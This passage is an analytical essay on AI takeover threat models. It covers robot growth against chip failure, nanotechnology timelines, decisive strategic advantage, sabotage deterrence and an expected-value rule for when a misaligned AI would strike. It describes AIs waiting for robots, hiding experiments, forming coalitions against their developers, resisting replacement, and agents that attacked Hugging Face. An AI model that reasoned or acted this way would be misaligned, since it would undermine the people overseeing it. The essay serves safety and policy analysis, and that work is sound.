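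This speed is for an economy that people have already automated. If growth starts from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. These estimates are also for a working world economy with investors and human workers, which an AI would lose if it attacked too early.

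Later work in the same series gives faster rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows producers to choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other production methods, and puts the maximum continuous growth rate at between 1 and 2 per year, at which output would double every four to eight months. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought that advanced chip production might be the main limit on growth, though probably not enough to prevent a fairly fast expansion.

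Binder argues that a few jobs robots can't do would not slow growth much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because the people freed from the other tasks could all do that one. This is a reasonable argument about output, but an AI that wants to get rid of people would still need some of them if the remaining task were repairing the machines that make chips.

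### Robot production in 2026

Factories already use many robots, but most are specialised machines that people install, program and repair. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), counts a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate the number would double in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 during the year. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that 354,000 of them were in China, and the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5 to 10 per cent a year through 2029. IFR (2026) separately counts almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

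Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are growing much faster. Estimates of how many were shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 and another of more than 22,000, the latter from Counterpoint Research. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year before (Gasgoo, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026).

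Few of these robots do industrial work. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that, according to Counterpoint, more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, education, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots together. Some of those work on real production lines, but running a chip factory and everything that supplies it would take much more than that.

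Cotra thinks control software is the main limit on humanoid robots, while Lee puts more weight on their bodies. If Cotra is right, better AI could suddenly make many existing robots useful. Binder points out that people have used remotely controlled machines for skilled work, including surgery, for decades. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. The robot would have to last that long without expensive repairs, and Lee doubts that today's robots can.

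### Failing chips against multiplying robots

A simple calculation shows why the doubling time matters. Suppose an AI loses all its human workers but has 10,000 robots that can make more robots without help. Its chips fail at random and last six years on average, the middle of AI Impacts' range. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

After *t* years, the share of chips still working is e^(−*t*/6), so half remain after 6 × ln 2 ≈ 4.2 years. If the robots double every *T* years, their number is 10,000 × 2^(*t*/*T*).

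| Years without people | Chips still working | Robots, doubling every six months | Robots, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| 4.2 | 50% | 3.2 million | 42,000 |
| 5 | 43% | 10 million | 57,000 |
| 20 | 4% | Far beyond any realistic limit | 10 million |

If the number of robots doubles every six months, the AI has about 10 million after five years, while more than two-fifths of its chips still work. If it can also rebuild chip production in that time, it survives. If the number doubles every two years, the AI has about 57,000 robots after five years and takes 20 years to reach 10 million. By then it has lost about 96 per cent of its chips.

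Six months is an optimistic assumption for the AI. Humanoid shipments grew about that fast in the year to mid-2026, but human workers built those robots. The four-to-eight-month estimate in *Part 3* is for a complete automated economy running at maximum speed, whereas 10,000 robots in an abandoned economy would have to repair a great deal before they could build anything.

The calculation could underestimate or overestimate how long the AI could run on its original chips. If it needed only 1 per cent of them, random failures would take nearly 28 years to reduce the stock that far, so even the slower robots might save it. But if the chips wore out at similar ages instead of failing at random, nearly all of them could be gone within ten years. The calculation also leaves out electricity, which the AI would have to secure long before it ran short of chips.

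The simplest way for the AI to improve its chances would be to wait. If people had already built a million capable robots, the AI would have 10 million in under seven years even if the number doubled only every two years, and about a third of its chips would still be working. At that rate, starting with a million robots instead of 10,000 would save about thirteen years. Companies would be buying the robots to save on wages, so the AI would not need a secret factory to build them.

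## How soon an AI could build atom by atom

An AI with self-copying molecular machines would not have to wait for companies to build a million robots, because the machines could supply its power, computers and repairs. If a superintelligence could develop them within weeks, it would have them before governments could respond, and whether it strictly needed them would matter little. If the work took thirty years, the AI would have to keep control, or at least keep running, until then by other means, such as persuasion, money and people's dependence on it. The argument for takeover would then depend entirely on those means.

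Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that the AI would have to do some experiments. They disagree about how many it would need and how fast it could run them.

### Why more thought might mean fewer experiments

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology because the work seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They don't expect the testing to take very long.

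MIRI conceded in its reply to Davis that fast thinking alone would not remove the waiting. But on another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better thinker could shorten it. It could notice that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once and untangle the results afterwards. It could order one bacterium that makes a whole set of drugs, instead of ordering each drug from a laboratory. If ten explanations remained, it could build a device that works under all of them.

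The main historical example offered for thought replacing an experiment is Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers tested its prediction about starlight during an eclipse in 1919, but careful physicists already had good reason to believe the theory because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The example is fair, but the physicists' reasoning relied on decades of measurements of Mercury. An AI designing molecular machines could replace an experiment in the same way only if chemists have already collected the data it needs.

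Their other example is the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take fifteen years. They finished two years early, having mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better equipment and methods. That pace is impressive, but it took about a decade of work to reach, and the whole project took only 13 per cent less time than planned.

### The attempt to build with diamond

In 2021 Yudkowsky began using the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for tiny machines that would copy themselves using sunlight and air. In 2023 a computational physicist asked what had happened when people tried to build with diamond, then posted a long critique of the idea on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

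The main attempt to build atom by atom was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to first place atoms on diamond, then assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

Most of their work was theoretical. In one study, they simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. Friction can't hold single atoms, so the tool has to bond chemically with its cargo and break that bond at the right moment. The carbon bonded to the surface easily, but it often came away when the tool withdrew. A tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed in four simulations out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later study, the germanium tool worked reliably, though the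 critic doubted this result. The simulations also showed that two tools would fuse if they touched.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. After ten months of work on diamond, his team had only a few poor images of the surface. Their microscope's probe lost its atomic sharpness whenever it touched the diamond, and each time they had to move it to a piece of metal to repair it. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare.

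The critic guessed from this history that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts had been too optimistic before. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. But these forecasts were wrong about how fast a few underfunded people would work, so they are weaker evidence about how fast a superintelligence with many laboratories would work.

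### Carbon atoms on silicon

The critic wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms on a surface had proved too hard. Three years later, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, did it hundreds of times, on silicon instead of diamond. Freitas and Merkle co-authored the paper reporting the work.

The company's method inverts the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny current between them. In the inverted version, upright molecules on a surface act as the tips. They image a flat silicon chip above them, which is also where the building happens. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* and used it to remove single hydrogen atoms.

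Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used it to add carbon. They worked in a very high vacuum at 4 kelvin, about −269°C, and placed each pair of atoms as follows:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two sites where carbon could bond.
2. They removed a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, exposing the pair of carbon atoms it carried.
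3. They lowered the chip towards the tool, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each try, until the carbon bonded to it.
4. They pulled the chip away, and the carbon stayed behind.

The team placed nine pairs in an X shape, 18 atoms in all. It also stacked second pairs on earlier ones to make four-atom chains. The four steps for building two such chains side by side succeeded in 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of attempts. Multiplied together, these rates give about a 70 per cent chance of completing the eight-atom structure without a mistake.

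This is real mechanosynthesis, but larger objects would need far better reliability. The most compact design for a molecular arm has 2,596 atoms. Building it from carbon pairs would take 1,298 steps, and even at a 97 per cent success rate per step, the chance of finishing without an error would be less than one in 10¹⁶. An even chance would require no more than about one failure in 1,900 steps. For a self-copying machine with Freitas's minimum of 70 million atoms, the limit would be about one failure in 50 million steps. Correcting mistakes along the way would greatly relax these requirements.

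In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report a first, very simple error correction, in which they could pick up a stray silicon atom that had landed on the surface. But on silicon without the protective hydrogen, their tool deposited its carbon only about 54 per cent of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. This limited them to about five planned steps in a row.

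The company wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing, has applied for patents and keeps its data private, but its published images and counts are detailed enough to take seriously. Still, each tool molecule delivers one pair of atoms and is then used up, whereas Drexler's proposed arm would make a million placements a second.

### How far simulation can replace the laboratory

An AI could skip most of this work if it could calculate in advance what every tool would do. The laws that govern atoms and electrons are known well enough, but solving the equations accurately takes an enormous amount of computing.

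The head of a molecular nanotechnology company, commenting on the 2023 critique, argued that reliable predictions need methods whose computation grows as the seventh power of the number of electrons. Doubling the number of electrons takes 128 times as much computation, and a million times more computing power allows a system only about seven times as large. Less demanding methods require computation that grows as the third or fourth power, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences that determine a reaction's outcome.

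This commenter overstated parts of the problem, such as by saying that accurate methods can't handle anything bigger than helium. Chemists routinely use seventh-power methods on molecules with dozens of atoms. But the Ottawa experiments show that the basic worry is sound. When the tool pulls away, the carbon stays on the chip only if its bond to the tool breaks before its bond to the silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond to the tool was about 1 per cent stronger, so on those figures alone the carbon should have tended to leave with the tool, but in the laboratory it stayed on the chip more than nine times in ten. A more detailed simulation of the whole movement gave the right result, but researchers still needed the experiment to know which calculation to trust.

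Blue and colleagues' work supports the other side. They wanted a tool that would only remove silicon, and reasoned that a stronger bond inside the tool would achieve this. They replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, shortened its legs, and got the result they wanted in all 163 attempts. A good idea saved them a lot of trial and error, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do constantly.

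*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, explains why good ideas may not be enough to build a whole machine. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already tested every chip on it. Nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for molecular machines. An AI would have to create one, and it could not get the data from unrelated experiments.

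#### The reply from protein folding

Yudkowsky answered the essay by recalling a claim he made in 2008. He had suggested only that a superintelligence could work out how special proteins, chosen to be predictable, would fold. People told him this was too hard. AlphaFold, an AI far short of superintelligence, later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. He thinks the arguments against nanotechnology would have led people to the wrong answer about folding too.

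AlphaFold's success is a good reason to distrust claims that a scientific problem is beyond any AI, but it is less convincing as a guide to timing. AlphaFold learned from a public database of protein structures that experimenters had built up over decades. No such database exists for the parts of diamond machines, so an AI would have to generate the data or work without it.

Commenters disagreed sharply about whether an AI would need experiments to design machines that build atom by atom. One gave 10,000 of the best engineers and scientists perhaps a 40 per cent chance of designing such machines if they had a billion years to think but no useful experiments. The company head said they would certainly fail and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. That comparison is unfair, because chemists have published a huge amount about how atoms behave.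 But some published results are wrong, and without a laboratory the engineers could not easily tell which.

Others suggested that an AI could avoid the hard calculations by choosing designs that don't depend on them, just as engineers built good bridges long before they could calculate the stresses. The company head partly agreed, saying that simulations that need little computing power work well for large, rigid, slow-moving parts. But the chemical reactions that would make those parts are harder, and the company head expected them to require years of laboratory work, whether people or machines did it. That is far longer than the week in Sable's story but far shorter than sixty years.

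### Proteins as a separate route

An AI would not have to start with diamond. Around 2015, Open Philanthropy interviewed five people who knew the field and found them divided between two routes. The "soft" route starts with proteins or DNA that assemble themselves in water, and the "hard" route uses microscopes to move atoms. Drexler and the physicist Richard Jones preferred the soft route, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard one. But Jones doubted that soft machines could ever build hard ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares's plan depends on that step.

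Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, while the Ottawa researchers keep their tools in a vacuum because the exposed carbon on them reacts with almost anything it touches. Bone and wood show that proteins can help make strong materials in water, but not that they can place each atom where an engineer wants it.

AI is already useful for the protein stage. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five target proteins, and specialised models filled in the amino acids and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. RFdiffusion, a specialised design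 model, had achieved 19 per cent in its original paper. When the models only had to redesign the binding loops of six small antibodies, 70 per cent of 182 versions worked.

Success varied a lot between targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18 successes for one target and one for another. It notes that binding is only an early step, and that stability, biological activity and safety need further tests.

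A success rate of 11 per cent is not a great obstacle when many designs can be tested. If each design has an independent 10.9 per cent chance of working, testing twenty gives about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. But if a machine needed twenty new parts and its designer made one untested attempt at each, the chance that all of them worked would be about one in 10¹⁹. Testing therefore matters far more here than a modest improvement in design, which supports the critics' view that nobody will get a complex machine right first time.

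People would not necessarily have to do the testing. In another trial, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed proteins for 16 targets without human input. Outside laboratories made and tested the proteins, and found working ones for 14 of the 15 targets that gave clear results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, run with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 cut the cost of making protein by 40 per cent. OpenAI calls repeated testing the bottleneck in much of biology and built the laboratory to speed it up.

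This is still a long way from general construction. A protein that builds would have to pick up the right molecule, hold it in the right place, let go and repeat, alongside many other parts doing the same, whereas a protein that binds has to stick to one thing. Chemists in Britain have made a molecular arm that moves a cargo from one spot to another, but they have to change the acidity of the liquid to drive each movement.

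An AI could also redesign living cells instead of moving from biology to diamond. But *Making Nanobots* points out that the cells would have to communicate with the AI and carry out its instructions, which would itself take a lot of research.

### Epoch AI's call for roadmaps

Most forecasts in this dispute are guesses about either the AI or the technology, and few people have carefully combined the two. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, responds to Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AIs will develop things like molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process". Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AIs will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but it is less sure that a supply of brilliant workers is all we need to develop nanotechnology.

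Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology exactly, specify the number of AI workers, their thinking speed and the equipment they control, and then estimate how long the work would take. It gives no date for nanotechnology. The only public example it could think of is Binder's work on solar power, in which a system built with plentiful robot labour doubles within weeks.

Engineers have sometimes foreseen a technology long before anyone could build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI, which cites such predictions, admits that it picked successes. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that such rockets were possible, and he could not have used his equation to predict how long they would take to build.

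A rough version of Epoch AI's exercise shows which assumption matters most. Take the critic's sixty years as the time people would need. Suppose an AI thinks 10,000 times faster than they do, and does the laboratory work *m* times faster by choosing better experiments and running more of them at once. If people would spend *A* years thinking and *B* years in the laboratory, the AI needs

*T* = *A*/10,000 + *B*/*m* years.

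| Laboratory share of the sixty years | No faster in the laboratory | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 50% | 30 years | 3 years | 4 months |
| 90% | 54 years | 5 years | 6 months |

In the table, the thinking never takes more than two days, so making the AI even smarter helps only if it reduces the laboratory work. Sixty years may be too long a starting point, since more money and people would shorten it without any AI. The table also assumes that the machines are possible. To finish in weeks, the AI needs laboratory work to be a small share of the project and also has to speed that work up a hundredfold. A few years is much easier to defend, and Cotra's estimate of a year or two is near the middle of the table.

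If an AI would need a few years to learn to build atom by atom, it would have to survive those years without the technology. It would also need laboratories, which people own and could close. An AI that already had a winning position could take its time, but one that needed nanotechnology to win one would have to keep its experiments secret or get people to pay for them as medical or computing research.

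### Signs that the technology is getting close

Progress on these points would show that general construction was drawing near:

| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One error in thousands of steps, or automatic repair | About one failure in 15 when adding carbon to prepared silicon |
| A solid part with thousands of atoms, each in its planned place | Patterns of 18 carbon atoms and chains of four |
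| Building without extreme cold | Carbon placed at −269°C; silicon removed at −196°C |
| Designed proteins that place other molecules in a chosen order | Designed proteins that bind to a target |
| Simulations that correctly predict new reactions before anyone tests them | Useful guidance, but near-ties still need experiments |
| Laboratories that do unfamiliar experiments without people | AI-run laboratories for some routine protein work |
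| Tools that build the next set of tools | Chemists make the tools by ordinary methods |

The last two would change the timetable most. Until they happen, people have to prepare samples, repair microscopes and make the tools, and an AI can't speed them up much. Once machines did that work, better AI would speed up the laboratory work as well as the thinking, and progress that had taken years might take months.

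Most of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a dangerous advance would be very unlikely to surprise someone who watched the field closely, unless a government or company ran a large secret project. They were thinking of human researchers, who publish papers and move between laboratories. An AI working through a private company might do neither. A self-copying machine would be unmistakable evidence of such an advance, but the warning would come very late, because its copies could multiply enormously within days.

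## Rivals, deterrence and the odds an AI would accept

If an AI needed several years to automate chip-making or learn to build atom by atom, other developers would be working on their own AIs in the meantime, and a government that discovered its takeover plan might attack. The time before a rival reaches the same ability limits how long the AI's plan can take. The AI would also have to decide whether its chance of winning justified the risk of trying.

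### How a gradual lead could become decisive

Christiano expected AI to transform the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together. On this view, close competitors would keep any one project in check. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast but not that conclusion. He saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would still get far enough ahead to take over the world if it chose.

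Kokotajlo thinks that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a thirty-year advantage would take between about four months and three years to build up.

A project could gain such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret. Suppose every project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secret ideas can then use more ideas than any other, even if its rivals together discover far more. It would not have to out-research the rest of the world, which Christiano had argued a small group must do.

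Kokotajlo responds to the objection that secrets leak by arguing that spies and careless employees would not become 10 to 100 times more effective just because research had sped up. Soviet spies worked inside the American atomic bomb project, and the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build its own bomb. But the Soviets also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas someone who steals an AI's weights needs only enough chips to run them. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said security experts at major AI companies had told him that the Chinese government had probably already penetrated those companies.

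A company that keeps its best technology secret also loses the income from selling it, and in a very fast-growing economy its backers could soon be poor compared with those of other companies. The company could avoid some of this loss by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as search companies do with their search engines.

The thirty-year figure comes from great powers, which already made up a large part of the world economy. A project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's income would have to double its income about seventeen times to match the world total, so it would need a much longer lead or some way of using other people's resources.

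### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In his January 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew the central step of his argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

A project with 300 secret ideas would be three years ahead of rivals who discover 100 ideas a year. If the rivals sped up to 1,000 ideas a year, its lead would shrink to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas, enough for a thirty-year lead at the old pace. Although a project needs a shorter lead when progress is faster, the same number of secret ideas also gives it a shorter lead.

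Kokotajlo imagines two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If most of their acceleration came from a wind that pushed both cars equally, the gap in seconds would shrink. Published research acts like that wind because it helps the leader and its rivals alike.

He did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought it would probably be enough for one company to do 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a transition lasting several years. He also pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might capture a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily.

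Automated research is the most common reason for expecting a lead to grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the view that once AIs do nearly all AI research, even a small gap would widen faster and faster, until nobody could close it. But if a rival starts the same process three months later with similar resources, it could remain three months behind while the gap in ability becomes enormous. The outcome then depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible in those three months.

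An AI with machines that copied themselves every day probably could, but Sable, whose plan takes about three years, could not. An AI with weaker technology generally needs more time, so it depends more on rivals being slow, unaware or willing to join it.

### Several AIs acting together

Closely matched competitors would protect people less if they were AIs with a common interest. By 2021, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible disaster was that powerful AIs would abandon the humans they worked for and join a new coalition, much as factions do in a coup or revolution. Such a coalition might have few members; in the interview with Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its best one to three AIs, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything.

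In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong describes how a larger and more varied group of AIs might organise itself. The AIs could begin with a strike against companies that used their labour, then pool money for research that benefited all of them. Later they might set up a force to protect one another, and eventually impose taxes. They could fight without having a state, since most modern wars are civil wars, and a weak country might be an easy place to start one.

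He also explains why such groups can fail. Twenty people can overpower one person with six bullets, but only if enough of them rush forward together. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate, though they shared a developer and a problem. AIs with different makers and aims would have to trust each other with a secret that any one of them could reveal to humans for a reward.

If the AIs did win, they would also have to divide the result. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the AIs would leave nothing for people unless one of them already cared about us. But each AI would expect a smaller share than if it had won alone, which could make some of them unwilling to take part.

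### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe or from cutting off the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948.

One reason is that the Americans had few bombs, only nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. Bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet defences, and the Soviet army could meanwhile have advanced into western Europe. Destroying cities would not have given the United States enough soldiers to occupy the Soviet Union or enough officials to run it. The bomb gave the United States an extraordinary technological advantage, but the Soviet Union could still have resisted.

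American leaders also chose not to try. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war while the opportunity lasted. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who later became a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. Preventive war never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, said of such a war that there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

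The United States had also just won a war and was the richest country in the world, so it had a lot to lose and only a moderate amount to gain. An AI might not care about the deaths and might be much less happy with its situation. American restraint is therefore weak evidence that an AI would hold back. The shortage of bombs, soldiers and officials is better evidence, because an AI with one excellent weapon could face the same problem.

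### What a nuclear-armed opponent could still do

The Soviet Union and other countries later built second-strike forces, nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and hit back. The best known are missile submarines, which can hide at sea for months. If both sides have such forces, neither can gain by attacking first, a situation called mutual assured destruction.

To be decisive against a nuclear power, an advantage must defeat at least one part of this arrangement. Pimpale describes several ways to do so:

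- kill the leaders or cut their communications, so that nobody can order the retaliation;
- destroy the missiles and submarines before they launch;
- shoot down the missiles, or shelter the population from them;
- have an attacker that doesn't care about the damage.

The second is harder than it sounds, because a few surviving submarines are enough to retaliate. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, the attacker would need 99.9 per cent reliability against each submarine, without being able to rehearse the full attack. *The three main doctrines* lists technologies that people think AI could use to solve this problem, including cyberattacks that disable the retaliation, missile defences and huge drone swarms. The calculation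 would not apply if one flaw in a shared communications system could disable every submarine, because the chances of disabling each would no longer be independent.

Many routes to takeover would not lead a government to use these weapons. A government can't retaliate for a pandemic that it believes is natural, or bomb a company when its own hospitals and army depend on that company's AI. Second-strike forces are a serious obstacle to takeover by open war, so an AI without overwhelming technology has a strong reason to avoid that route.

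But a weapon that depends on secrecy is hard to use as a threat. Pimpale distinguishes weapons that still work after the other side learns of them, such as nuclear missiles, from those that work only while hidden. A country can win concessions just by threatening to use the first kind. If an AI depended on a hidden drone factory or a secret flaw in a power grid, threatening to use it would give people a chance to remove it, so the AI would have to attack to get any benefit.

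### Sabotaging a rival's project

If a superintelligence could defeat second-strike forces, governments might not wait to see whether a rival built one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence based on this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Under what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

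A state's attacks might escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and then to bombing data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks has suggested, as a trigger, thousands of AIs doing AI research without people, which he calls an intelligence recursion.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that this kind of deterrence would work, although MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky, had called for states to be willing to bomb illegal data centres. Deterrence requires rivals to be able to tell when a state has crossed a line. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a government could keep taking small steps without giving its rivals a clear reason to act. MIRI also thinks sabotage would delay a project more often than end it, because developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged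 only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In MIRI's tabletop exercises, the United States and China often sabotage each other, which slows both projects but doesn't stop them.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise argues that watching a rival is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack crosses an obvious line.

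Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM resembles a strike on a country's nuclear programme more than retaliation for a nuclear attack. A state can disrupt any project that looks dangerous, and needn't prove who did what. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Large data centres are also hard to hide or bury. They think some vagueness about the trigger can help, as it does when American generals say that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response.

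I find the critics more convincing when they argue that sabotage couldn't stop a determined state for good, but I find Hendrycks and Khoja more convincing when they argue that states would try it. Even a delay of a few months would matter if the leader were only a few months ahead. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because other countries could see both.

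The threat of sabotage could also help an AI that wanted to take over, because if a country hardened its data centres in response, its own government might find them harder to shut down. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against this. Kokotajlo, who spoke to Lawfare about a plan called *AI 2040*, now favours a less hostile approach in which the United States and China are extremely open about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race.

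### Deterring an AI that has no country

MAIM threatens governments and companies. An AI that had already turned against its makers might not mind if they lost their investment, and it would have no citizens to protect. Goldstein points out that people would struggle to limit a war against it. Armies often spare enemy civilians in the hope that the enemy will spare theirs, but there may be no AI civilians to spare. An AI's computers might be in human cities, so striking them could kill the people the strike was meant to defend.

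An AI does have its hardware to lose, however. A government that could destroy most of that hardware could seriously threaten the AI, especially if its copies were in a few large, remote data centres. The threat would weaken as the AI spread to more places.

For the threat to work, the AI must also expect to fare better in peace than in war. If an AI expects its developer to replace it next month anyway, the prospect of deletion gives it little reason to behave. Governments can improve deterrence by making a failed takeover worse for the AI or by making peace better for it, and they have far more room to do the second.

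### How sure the AI would have to be

This can be put as a simple rule. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of its chance of success if it acts now. Let *W* be the value it puts on winning, *L* the value of trying and failing, and *S* the value of waiting. If it acts, it expects *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*. If it tries to get the most value on average, it acts when

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*.

Subtracting *L* from both sides gives *p*(*W* − *L*) > *S* − *L*, so the AI acts when

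*p* > (*S* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*),

provided that it prefers winning to failing. If winning is worth 100 and failing is worth 0, an AI that values waiting at 10 needs a chance of more than 10 per cent. One that values waiting at 60 needs more than 60 per cent.

| Value of waiting (*S*) | Chance needed if failing is worth 0 | Chance needed if failing is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 30 | 30% | 65% |
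| 60 | 60% | 80% |
| 90 | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows that a worse failure would discourage even a dissatisfied AI. But it is hard to see what people could do to an AI that it would find as bad as winning is good, beyond shutting it down and undoing its work.

The AI uses its own estimate of *p*, which could be wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put great effort into defeating a check that apparently didn't exist. An AI that greatly overestimated its chances might attack early and fail. The failed attack could do terrible damage, but it would also warn everyone else.

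#### When waiting gets worse

The value of waiting includes the chance to try later. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of success today and will have an 80 per cent chance in a year if it is still running. It values winning at 100, and both failure and replacement at 0, so acting now is worth 30. If there is a 10 per cent chance that people will replace it within the year, waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 80 per cent, waiting is worth only 0.2 × 80 = 16, so it acts now. Acting now becomes the better choice when the chance of replacement exceeds 62.5 per cent.

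An AI whose abilities are growing quickly and whose position is safe therefore has good reason to behave well for a long time, whatever its goals. The same AI might attack at poor odds if it learns that its developer will soon retrain it, that a rival will overtake it, or that another country is about to bomb its data centre. Pimpale expects anyone willing to use a decisive advantage to use the first good one they get, because competitors might catch up. Sotala similarly describes desperate AIs that attack early because they fear stronger rivals.

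This makes some safety measures riskier than they look. Announcing months in advance that a suspect AI will be shut down gives it a motive and time to prepare. Removing its access first would reduce its chance of a successful takeover before it had a reason to hurry.

### Carlsmith on easy and difficult takeovers

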